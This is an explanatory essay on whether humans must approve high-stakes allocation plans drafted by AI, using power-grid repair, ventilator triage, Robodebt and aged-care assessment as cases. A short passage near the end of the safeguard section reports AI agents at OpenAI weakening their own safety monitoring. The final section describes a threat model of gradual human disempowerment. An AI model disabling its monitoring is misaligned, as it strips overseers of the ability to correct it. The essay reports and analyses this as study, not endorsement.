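# Human authorisation of high-stakes allocation decisions proposed by AI in infrastructure and healthcare

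## The decisions at issue and what it means to authorise them

An allocation decision determines who or what receives a scarce resource, such as electricity during a shortage, a donated kidney, investment capital or a share of a public works budget. People have used formulas and computer models to help make these decisions for decades, but software now drafts far more of the decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can compare the options and write a complete plan, and in some settings they can send it straight to the equipment or payment system that carries it out. Sometimes the plan is better than the one the responsible people would have made. Philosophers, regulators and engineers disagree about whether those people must still approve the plan before it takes effect, partly because they have different ideas of what approval is for.

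In *Restoring Power Fairly*, Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026) simulated repairs to a small test power network after a storm had broken six lines and split the customers into seven areas. An optimiser, a program that searches for the plan scoring best on a stated objective, drew up the repair schedule for the next 24 hours. When set to minimise total cost, it sent crews first to areas with heavier demand, and Area 6, which uses less power and has no generator of its own, had no power for 17 hours. When set to do the best it could for the worst-served location, it scheduled Area 6's line earlier and cut that blackout to 10 hours. The fairer plan cost 52 per cent more (about $22,400 against $14,700), and some customers in Area 2 lost more of their evening supply.

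Suppose a control-room supervisor receives the cheapest plan, cannot think of a better one, and signs it. Signing does not restore anyone's power sooner. It may give someone a chance to notice a mistake, and it records who made the decision in case things go wrong. It may also matter for a different reason, because the residents of Area 6 could agree that somebody has to wait and still want to know who had the right to decide that it would be them.

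### The five steps of a decision

In a standard economic account of how organisations divide up a decision, *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) distinguished four steps: initiation (generating a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They argued that large companies, mutual funds and non-profits assign ratification and monitoring to people who do not propose or implement the decisions, because managers who do not bear the losses from their decisions need someone to check them.

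When software proposes an allocation, someone must first state the aim in a form the program can use. The decision then has five steps: setting the aim, proposing a plan, authorising it, executing it and reviewing it afterwards. The first step can shape much of the plan. In the model that Mao and colleagues built, a few numbers define the aim. One sets how strongly the plan favours poorly served locations, another sets how much of that protection remains when socially vulnerable neighbourhoods take priority, and a third caps the cost. With the cap 25 per cent above the minimum cost and no priority for vulnerable neighbourhoods, they tried three strengths of preference for poorly served locations. Each produced a plan that cost only 8.6 per cent more than the cheapest but gave the worst-served location less than it could have had. A supervisor who sees only the finished schedule has no say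 in how these numbers are set.

Authorisation is the act by which someone entitled to decide turns a proposal into a decision that others may carry out. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, sets two conditions that a bare signature can fail to meet: the person must have access to the relevant uncertainty, and must have a real chance to alter, limit or refuse the action. Hill's worry is about what drops out on the way up. An analyst writes, with moderate confidence, that one option is best so long as demand holds and a certain supplier stays available. After a few rounds of summary, the executive reads that the option is optimal. Nobody has blundered, yet the executive has approved something on thinner grounds than the analyst had. (Hill offers this as a theory and has not measured how often it happens.)

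Execution control is the practical power to start, withhold, change, stop or reverse a plan's execution. Someone can have this power without the right to authorise the plan, or have the right without the power. A minister may have the right to refuse a plan that a contractor's software has already begun to carry out, while a technician with access to the switches has no right to choose whose power goes off. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that a physician who disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion has no meaningful control unless the physician's correction takes effect. It also distinguishes the power to set a system's goals from the final say over its crucial choices, and a person can hold either without the other.

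Review can be equally ineffective when the reviewers cannot change the decision. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions.

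### The four places a human can stand

Under case-level approval, a person consents to each decision before it takes effect, as when a supervisor signs each night's repair schedule. Under supervision, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Standing authorisation is consent given in advance to every decision that follows a stated rule or stays within stated limits. For example, a utility's board might rule that no area may go without power for more than twelve hours if crews can prevent it, and leave the schedule to the software. Humans can also review decisions afterwards, through a court, regulator or panel that hears appeals from those who lost out.

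Writers on AI oversight use other labels, which fit these places only roughly. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human in the loop" for a researcher who confirms the patients that software picks for a clinical trial, and "human on the loop" for staff who monitor software that processes reports of minor side effects and step in when it flags a problem. It defines a "human in command" as having ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations, which is case-level approval, as in the first example. None of the three labels covers appeals.

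Approval and supervision each have a weakness. Approval takes time, and *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino et al., 2024) describes a method that works out a fair set of power cuts in milliseconds, far faster than anyone could read it. Supervision works only if the supervisor notices the problem and the process can be stopped safely.

Standing authorisation leaves some cases unsettled. In 2025 the Texas legislature decided in advance that data centres and other large non-critical users must accept power cuts in a shortage, as Utility Dive reported. A year later the state's utility commission had to decide how this applied to a data centre paired with a generator on the same site. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, it ruled that the generator's capacity does not limit how much the data centre's power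 can be cut.

Appeals come too late to prevent some losses. Mao and colleagues point out that an area without power for the first 17 of 24 hours can receive at most 7/24 of its normal service over the day, however the operator shares out power afterwards. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

### Legitimacy

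The kind of legitimacy that matters for these disputes is the right to make a decision that binds others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces another sense of the word to the sociologist Max Weber, in which an authority is legitimate if people believe in it. Public acceptance determines legitimacy only in Weber's sense. People may put up with a rota of power cuts because they don't know who drew it up, and they may protest against one that the proper body adopted after a fair hearing.

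*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) treats legality as necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. It gives the example of the National Health Service, which the devolved governments run in Scotland and Wales while the UK Parliament keeps control of data protection and medical device rules. An AI system in a Scottish hospital could comply with those rules without its authority coming through the body that voters made responsible for the hospital.

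The relation between legitimacy and accuracy is the hardest to settle. Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, grants that some people know better than others what should be done in politics, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Mulligan replies that Estlund's objections to rule by the knowledgeable would be fatal to democracy as well. On Joseph Raz's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out for yourself. If Raz is right, a good record counts towards a right to decide, but only as a premise in an argument for that right. One could accept every figure in Mao and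 colleagues' simulation and still not know who may choose between the two plans.

### Better on which measure

From here on, a superior plan means one that scores better than the human alternative on a stated measure. The measure may leave out things people value, so a superior plan may not be better overall. The cheapest repair schedule is superior on cost, and the schedule that rescues Area 6 is superior on service to the worst-off. Mao and colleagues also tried plans that weighted unmet demand by social vulnerability, using scores they assigned at random. One location with the top vulnerability score then kept its full supply through the evening, while two neighbours with the lowest score took more of the cuts.

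According to *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), optimisation software by default applies a utilitarian conception of fairness, maximising total welfare, which in power grids can be unfair to particular locations because of where they sit on the line. *Fairly Wired* (2025) notes that most methods for sharing out power cuts work at the level of a network node, which serves many households, and are often unfair between those households.

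None of this justifies the operator's own plan. Utilities generally repair the high-voltage backbone first and then go where they can restore the most load quickly, with priority for hospitals and other critical services. That practice could easily leave Area 6 until last too, without anyone having written down the measure that put it there. Intuition is also an unreliable guide to how much fairness adds to costs. In Mao and colleagues' simulation, a moderate fairness setting raised costs by 88 per cent and the strictest one by 52 per cent, which few supervisors would have guessed.

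### Who authorises these decisions now

During a power shortage in Texas, the grid operator ERCOT orders how much demand must be cut in total, and each transmission operator's share of the cut is based on its share of the previous year's peak demand (ERCOT, *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply*, 2024). According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the transmission operators and local utilities choose whose power goes off because they know their own systems better than ERCOT or the commission does.

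In American organ transplantation, a national computer system ranks patients by a fixed formula, and the transplant team accepts or declines each organ offered. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people, some insurers use learned models to predict how long a patient will need care. However, only a qualified clinician may deny coverage on medical grounds.

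In finance, approval has moved furthest from the people whose money is at stake. Fama and Jensen observed that the scattered owners of large companies and mutual funds delegate even the ratification of decisions. Boards and clients set a mandate, and managers invest within it using optimisers and learned models. For public works, a legislature or council approves the funding and agencies rank the projects, usually with a scoring formula or a cost-benefit calculation.

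The kind of software affects what a person can authorise. A fixed formula gives the same answer to anyone who does the sum, so people can debate it beforehand. An optimiser has a stated objective, but on a sizeable problem nobody can predict its plan without running it. A learned model takes its behaviour from examples, and its aim may be hard to state. These kinds can also be combined. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes a language model trained to imitate an optimiser and propose which lines to switch off when a utility cuts power to prevent wildfires. Half of the model's plans failed a full simulation of the network's physics before training, and fewer than 10% did afterwards. Conventional software checks each proposal, and if none passes, the default is to do nothing.

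*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a wider shift in power systems, from models that forecast and optimise to language-model agents that call these models themselves and coordinate multi-step work. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) counts at least five agentic systems built for grids, some of which only advise the operator. It describes human decision-making as the main bottleneck now that parallel computing has sped up the numerical analysis.

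### Four positions

Engin and colleagues argue that a human must take part in making some governing decisions, which they call the Non-Delegable Core, because a machine cannot bear responsibility however good its output. Others value human approval as a safeguard, to the extent that people catch errors and injustices the system would miss. The EDPS takes a similar view, but warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Those who would carry out the better plan without waiting for approval reply that delay and ill-judged changes also cause harm. Advocates of standing authorisation want people to set the aims, rules and limits in advance and let the system act within them, which Hill's account of authority allows.

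Some of their disagreements are factual: how often reviewers catch a bad plan and how often they spoil a good one, whether there is time to ask, and whether anyone can actually stop a plan once it is under way. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about who may choose the measure, or whether consent to a rule covers results that nobody foresaw. If the repair software never made a mistake, anyone who wanted the supervisor's signature only as a safeguard would no longer have a reason to ask for it. Engin and colleagues might still ask for it, depending on whether leaving Area 6 in the dark belongs to the core, but they leave the core's exact boundary in particular fields for others to work out.

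## The case that authority over such decisions cannot pass to a machine

You have no right to take over a friend's finances, even if you invest better than they do, care about their welfare and would handle the money scrupulously. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use this example to separate three questions about power, which they take from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds it, how they exercise it, and what they use it for. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness bear on how someone decides, but do not establish why this person or body, rather than another, may decide at all.

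Critics of automation can miss the distinction too. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron trace the legitimacy of government agencies to public faith in their expertise, and worry that error-prone software undermines it. Stone and Mittelstadt object that this view would give an agency the right to use any accurate and fair system it fully understood.

Estlund's argument against rule by experts makes the same point about politics. An essay on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains what he calls the threat of epistocracy: if good results make a government legitimate, the people who know best how to achieve them seem entitled to rule. Estlund rejects the step from knowledge to authority because power over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.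 The same objection applies when the expert is an AI system. Even conclusive proof that a hospital's software saves more lives than its doctors do would not establish that the software has the authority to decide.

This is not by itself a reason to ignore the software. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that exercising illegitimate power can still be permissible, all things considered. Apartheid South Africa had no right to rule, they note, but it was better that it enforced the law against murder. Similarly, a hospital overwhelmed by casualties might be justified in following a triage list that nobody had the standing to authorise. The objection to who decided would remain, and the hospital would have to address it after the emergency.

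Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, modelled an argument about machines on Estlund's. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's chances to take part in or understand them. Danaher worries more about opacity, where people cannot follow a system's reasoning, than about secrecy in how governments collect and use data. Danaher considers two remedies, resistance (keeping such systems out of public decisions) and accommodation (helping people keep up with them). Danaher thinks neither is likely to work without risking other things people value in public decision-making. Albania has since come close to the case Danaher had in mind. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the Albanian government announced that an AI avatar would select all public supply contracts, worth more than a billion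 dollars a year, to eliminate corruption and bias.

### The argument for a Non-Delegable Core

Danaher's argument would lose much of its force if the software could explain itself well. The argument that Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, introduced, and that Engin and colleagues later developed, would not. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision that exercises governing power over people is legitimate only if someone is accountable for it.
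2. Accountability takes more than logs, audits and explanations, which software can supply. Someone must bear responsibility and be open to sanction, removal or overruling.
3. Nobody can bear responsibility for authority that is not theirs, so an unbroken chain of authorisation must connect the decision to the people it binds.
4. Authorisation is a relationship between humans, so a chain that ends in software ends in nobody.
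5. Some decisions turn on circumstances that no earlier rule could have specified, so writing the rule does not amount to making the decision.
6. Therefore a human must make those decisions, and must be present in the act of deciding.

None of these premises concerns the quality of the machine's output, and Engin and colleagues leave open whether machines judge better than people. In this they differ from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom they name as a predecessor and who argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, are closer to Weizenbaum, arguing that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Such arguments depend on what machines can't do, so they have to be reassessed with each new system. If a triage program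 came to weigh a family's grief as wisely as the best doctor, Weizenbaum's objection would weaken, but Engin and colleagues' would not.

The fourth premise is important to the argument, but Engin and colleagues defend it only by citing the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A legislature could pass a statute appointing a program to share out flood-defence money, and anyone could then trace the program's authority back to the voters. The legislature could also, in a sense, remove the program by repealing the statute. But the program could not bear responsibility for a bad allocation. So the fourth premise seems to rest on the second, and the disagreement is about whether it is enough that people can remove the decision-maker, or whether the decision-maker must also be something that can be at fault.

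The first four premises show at most that some person or institution must answer for the decision. Only the fifth requires a human to take part in making it, and people who would rather authorise rules in advance reject that premise.

### Four criteria and four decisions

A decision belongs to the core if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences or requires moral judgement that depends on context. Engin and colleagues use "fundamental rights" to mean rights whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards. They leave each field to draw its own boundary, so the classifications below are open to argument.

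| Decision | Fundamental rights | Coercive power | Irreversible consequences | Contextual moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two patients gets the last ventilator | Yes | If staff take it from a patient already using it | Yes | Yes |
| Whose power goes off for an hour in a shortage | Rarely | Arguably, as customers cannot refuse | Rarely | Little, if a rota exists |
| Whether a bank lends to a small business | No | No | Seldom | Some |
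| Whether to close a flood barrier | If people live in the water's path | If closing it floods someone else | Yes | None at a fixed water level, much if operators must choose whom to flood |

The ventilator is the clearest case. Doctors may have to weigh one patient's better chances against another's earlier arrival, and whoever loses may die.

Whether a power cut falls within the core depends on which customers lose power. An hour without electricity is a nuisance for most households but could kill someone who relies on an oxygen machine at home. A utility cannot classify a particular cut unless it knows which customers have such equipment. If it does know, it could exempt those customers and leave the rest of the rota to software.

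The loan is the easiest to delegate. A refused business can usually apply elsewhere, and the lender's power already rests on laws that a legislature passed. A pattern of refusals raises a separate concern. Engin and colleagues distinguish single decisions from the "aggregate core", patterns across many decisions whose combined effect damages a public's capacity to inform and govern itself. Their main example is content moderation. Lopsided lending, or a rota of power cuts that always starts in the same districts, does not obviously do such damage, but it fits their broader concern about disadvantage that builds up without anyone deciding on it. For the aggregate core, they require an institution to monitor and correct the patterns continuously, but they do not require a human in each decision.

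The flood barrier is the hardest case for the criteria. Closing a gate whenever the sea reaches a set height has irreversible consequences, and so does leaving it open. Read literally, the third criterion requires a person to decide each time, even though there is nothing left to judge, and it would require the same for most emergency equipment. The fifth premise does not support this requirement, because a rule set in advance can specify the case completely. The situation is different if closing the gate saves a town by flooding a village, because that involves moral judgement and coercion. Irreversibility alone therefore seems a poor reason to require a human decision every time, though it is a reason to set the rule carefully.

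### Better machines and machine reviewers

Engin and Hand describe an "accountability-capability paradox". As a system improves, people face more pressure to hand decisions to it and become less able to second-guess it. An official who always defers to the system has in effect delegated the decision. Engin and colleagues therefore conclude that institutions must be designed to keep human authority in place however capable the system becomes.

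Engin and colleagues' example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The government progressively removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The example shows how human review can weaken, but the system was not capable. Engin and colleagues allow for this by saying that perceived capability creates the same pressure as real capability. Ordinary office incentives can also create that pressure. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment claims, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the draft signs it. If the referee revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy.

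Two papers make the paradox more precise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that as the gap in capability widens, oversight weakens most where overseers have to follow the system's reasoning, and less where they can intervene from outside. A supervisor may still be able to stop a repair schedule that nobody in the control room understands, but would struggle to justify the schedule to the residents who have to wait. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) offers a theorem that when people and AI agents work together beyond a certain level of autonomy, no way of assigning responsibility can meet all the theorem's conditions. These include that people answer only for what they helped to cause and could have known about, and that their shares of responsibility account for the whole outcome. An organisation past that point must give up one of the conditions or reduce the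 system's autonomy.

These results are awkward for Engin and colleagues as well as for their opponents. If a person cannot meaningfully question the machine, involving them in the decision may only provide someone to blame. For decisions in the core, Engin and colleagues' argument may therefore require systems that people can question, even if those systems perform worse.

Engin and colleagues argue that having a second AI system review the first lengthens the chain of authorisation without reaching anyone who can bear responsibility. Engin and Hand add that such hierarchies obscure responsibility and invite failure, and they propose AI audit courts and algorithmic juries instead. The argument from Engin and colleagues succeeds as a point about accountability, but it doesn't show that machine reviewers are useless, and they themselves want automated monitoring to find the cases that need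 human judgement. A person who rejects a ventilator allocation because a checking program found an error in it has still made the decision. The argument rules out only arrangements in which the chain doesn't end with a person. Engin and colleagues respond in the same way to the claim that algorithms are more consistent than officials, saying that consistency improves what a system does but doesn't settle who is responsible for it.

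### Is there a right to a human decision?

The people affected by a decision might also have a claim to have a human make it. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with some exceptions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues that such a right must mean human judgement after the machine has classified someone, because people already choose a system's aim, training data and design. Huq examines four justifications and finds that none supports a general right.

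Machines are often more accurate than people. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, whom Huq cites, estimated that using machine forecasts could cut the share of domestic-violence defendants who reoffend after release from 20 to 10 per cent. Huq also cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human choices, which found far fewer.

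A second justification is that people should be able to take part and give their reasons. Huq takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official found the mistake. But reviewers who catch some errors can add others. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply and almost doubled in some places. These differences are not necessarily errors, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Huq also doubts that human attention is always more dignified, because a welfare claimant may find a stranger's appraisal more humiliating than a computer's.

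The third justification is that the state owes people a reasoned decision about them as individuals. Huq replies that designers build reasons into a system beforehand, and that a machine can consider individual facts while a human relies on generalisations. The last justification concerns wider effects, such as the power that prediction gives to governments and large companies. Huq shares this concern but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance of power by each demanding a human decision. Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that meets professional standards, does not rely on flawed data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

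Much of this does not undermine the Non-Delegable Core. Huq asks what an individual may demand, whereas Engin and colleagues ask what makes a public decision binding. In a footnote, Huq finds the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on personal participation uncompelling, but admits to lacking a full theory of legitimacy with which to refute it. Huq also excludes machines from decisions that call for ethical judgement, which would probably leave the ventilator decision to the doctors. However, that exclusion rests on what machines could do in 2020 and were likely to do in the foreseeable future, so it is open to the same challenge as Weizenbaum's.

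### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

If good results don't confer the right to decide, something else must, and Stone and Mittelstadt test three theories of what that could be, all developed by philosophers mainly for the state. They are concerned with new relations of power, which often arise when an institution brings in outside experts. Other automated decisions may need no fresh justification, since a lender or insurer may already hold its power legitimately. When American courts adopted COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, the state in effect handed some of its power over pretrial detention to the company that made the program. The state's right to detain people did not settle whether the company was entitled to that power. An outside firm that sets the weights in a utility's repair software could be in a similar position.

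Private parties often use consent to create power over one another, but consent to a machine's authority would have to be informed and voluntary. People often don't know that a system is assessing them, and few could follow a model with millions of interdependent features. Many also have no reasonable alternative. This is most often true of the poor and marginalised, so a consent standard would leave them the most exposed to illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent might work where little is at stake. It would hardly work for a household with one electricity network or a patient who arrives unconscious.

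Public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires those in power to justify themselves by reasons no reasonable citizen would reject. Rawls meant it for the essentials of a constitution, on which Stone and Mittelstadt think there is enough agreement. Automated systems raise narrower questions, such as how to trade one kind of error against another, and reasonable people answer them differently. Whether to restore power first to the most customers or to the worst-served area looks like such a question. Public reason may work better where a system has become part of society's basic structure, or where the people affected share many beliefs, as members of a profession might.

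Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. It gives everyone equal influence over collective decisions, which answers the complaint that some people rule others. Voters can choose representatives on the basis of clear policies and contest what they do, and existing legislatures and regulators can set the limits within which experts work, so a referendum on each algorithm is not required. Real democracies fall short of equal influence because wealth and education are unequal, so on this account legitimacy comes in degrees. Overall, Stone and Mittelstadt find that the theories political philosophers rely on most fit automated systems badly, and they present even this one as only promising, with more work needed to apply it to particular cases.

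In their illustration, parliament and its regulators authorise insurers to set premiums and forbid them to discriminate, but nobody in parliament approves any particular premium. Democratic authorisation confers a power, and whoever holds that power makes the individual decisions. So the most promising of the three theories supports the claim that authority must come from the people it binds, but not the further claim that a human must make each decision.

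### Do standards for rulers apply to machines?

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) also challenges the argument, taking Danaher's case as its main example. It argues that opacity does not make rule illegitimate by itself. Opaque government is illegitimate because rulers who hide their reasons go on to breach their duties to the public and violate the public's rights against them. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards philosophers developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate therefore needs a new argument.

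This is a strong point against Danaher, but Engin and colleagues could accept it and draw the opposite conclusion. If a program cannot owe the public anything, that may be why it should not hold public authority, just as we would not excuse a judge from the duties of office because the judge was incapable of having them. The paper is right that this conclusion needs a separate argument, and Engin and colleagues' second premise is an attempt at one.

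The challenge also matters less for present allocation decisions than for a future in which algorithms govern alone. Hospitals, utilities and banks still deploy the software, and keep their duties when they do. A utility owes Area 6 an explanation whether or not its optimiser can have duties of its own.

### Could an institution answer instead?

If the utility can owe an explanation, perhaps it can also supply the accountability the argument requires, without a person involved in each decision. In defining accountability, Engin and colleagues allow "a human agent or institution" to bear responsibility. But when they reach the core, they require a human who is present in the act, and they rule out someone who supervises from a distance or reviews the results afterwards.

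Their own model of settled accountability fits the first answer better. They describe a minister who is personally responsible for every decision made under the minister's authority and whom parliament can remove. Ministers never saw most of those decisions. Civil servants made them, so a human was still involved, but accountability did not require that person to be the one who answered to parliament. An electricity board that adopts repair software, publishes the rule the software follows and whose members can be removed over the results would seem to satisfy the first three premises. It would also satisfy the fourth, because the chain of accountability would end with the board.

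Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right to a human decision has failed at every purpose proposed for it, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead of a general right to a human within it.

Democracies already give great power to central banks and constitutional courts that voters do not directly control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works because a legislature or electorate can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. Overseers could not do this with an AI system that understood them far better than they understood it. The members of the electricity board therefore control the decisions they answer for only if they can tell when the software is doing badly and can run the network without it.

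The fifth premise still supports a human presence in the remaining decisions, which no rule could settle beforehand. One compromise is to require a person only when someone stands to lose. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for humanitarian aid that ranks households and queues cases for review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A human can veto its choices, set the weights behind the ranking and ask why a household is ranked where it is. Such a rule could spare staff from approving routine grants while there is enough aid for everyone who qualifies. But when two patients need the same ventilator, moving one to the front of the queue rejects the other, so a hospital that followed the rule would need a person to make every such choice.

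## The case for human approval as a safeguard

Some people defend human approval as a precaution, which requires no theory of who can bear responsibility. Nobody yet knows how often software would choose badly when allocating a hospital's last ventilator, and a doctor may catch some of the bad choices. They doubt that anyone can yet be sure a plan with a better score is actually better, and they worry that control is easier to give up than to recover. A hospital that requires a doctor's approval can drop the requirement next year, but one that has already dropped it may by then have no doctor with any practice at making these decisions.

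They could accept delegation if the triage program built up a long enough record of good choices and the hospital could still take over from it. Engin and colleagues could not accept it for decisions in the core, however good the record.

Trust also has to cover what a system does while it carries out a plan. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). That month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

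### One flaw in every case

Suppose each of 1,000 benefit decisions has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. If separate caseworkers make them and err independently, about 20 will be wrong, and almost never more than 35. Now suppose one program makes them all, with a 2 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 20 wrong decisions, but there is now a 2 per cent chance that all 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer who finds the flaw in the first few cases can prevent the remaining errors.

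Before the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax records, and picked about 20,000 mismatched files a year for manual review. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, asked the employer for details. This account comes from the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

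Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews over three financial years and wanted most of them done online with little or no staff involvement. If a recipient did not explain a mismatch, the system spread the income their employer had reported evenly across the fortnights in the period and counted any resulting overpayment as a debt. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost the job could appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including fortnights when they had no income and rightly claimed support.

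In a 2015 pilot, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department after it wrote to them. The Commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same response rate, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

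The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the failures cost A$565 million, according to *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023). The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them.

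Murray and colleagues call the Robodebt algorithm "comparatively simple" and its harms entirely predictable, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that it was not technically an AI system. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence of how often a modern learned model errs, but better evidence of what an organisation loses when it removes the people who gather the facts. The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying the debts during the online phase. A clerk who only approved each notice would probably not have helped, because the averaged figure on the screen would have looked like proof. The earlier officers were useful because they asked recipients and employers for information that the computer did not have. A whistleblower later complained that staff could not even check the system's results against evidence that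 recipients had already supplied.

When essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. A patient whom one hospital wrongly turns away may find a bed at another that uses a different triage method, but hospitals that use the same program may all turn the patient away for the same reason. Separate reviewers in each hospital would restore some variety to these decisions, though only if they did not all defer to the program.

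### Losing the means to take over

A person who approves plans can refuse one only if somebody can produce another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisations could lose that ability early, through "anticipatory disinvestment". Once firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the human skill, even though the machines may not be ready. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary. For instance, a utility that expects software to schedule its repairs might stop training schedulers, and five years later have to use the software whether or not it works well.

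Robodebt is a mild example. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The department was able to hire them, but a utility could not hire experienced control-room operators in the middle of a storm. Still, the argument from disinvestment is about incentives, and we can only find out how quickly a particular workforce loses a particular skill by measuring it.

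Dependence on a supplier makes the problem worse. If an outside firm owns the repair software and only its engineers understand the settings, the utility's board can reject tonight's schedule but may have to ask the same firm for a replacement. The firm could also raise its price, change the model or go out of business. Requiring staff to work through plans and sometimes redo them would keep some of the knowledge inside the utility. If approval required only a signature, the utility would depend entirely on its fallback, a tested way to run the service without the AI system.

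Human control over a decision can be hard to restore even when the people trained to make it are still employed. Australia uses a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to classify older people's need for subsidised home care. Human assessors collect the information, but since 1 November 2025 they have been unable to override the program's classification, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?*. The department's early guidance had promised them that power. By June 2026 there had been 989 requests for review, according to HelloCare (2026). In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The next month a Senate committee called for a law restoring the override, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia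 Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If it does, even a partial return of human judgement will have taken 14 months, in a democracy with an active ombudsman and trained assessors available.

### When institutions no longer need people

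Kulveit and colleagues also make a much larger claim about why people might not regain control. They argue that governments and markets serve people's interests tolerably well partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave states a reason to educate them and extend political rights. Firms have needed workers, whose wages then made them customers worth serving.

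AI could gradually remove institutions' need for people, without any system seizing power. Firms that hand more decisions to AI would outcompete firms that keep strict human oversight, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed the process. A state that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Ordinary economic statistics would show little sign of the change, because people might for a while become richer in absolute terms as their share of influence fell. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if each AI system followed its designers' intentions.

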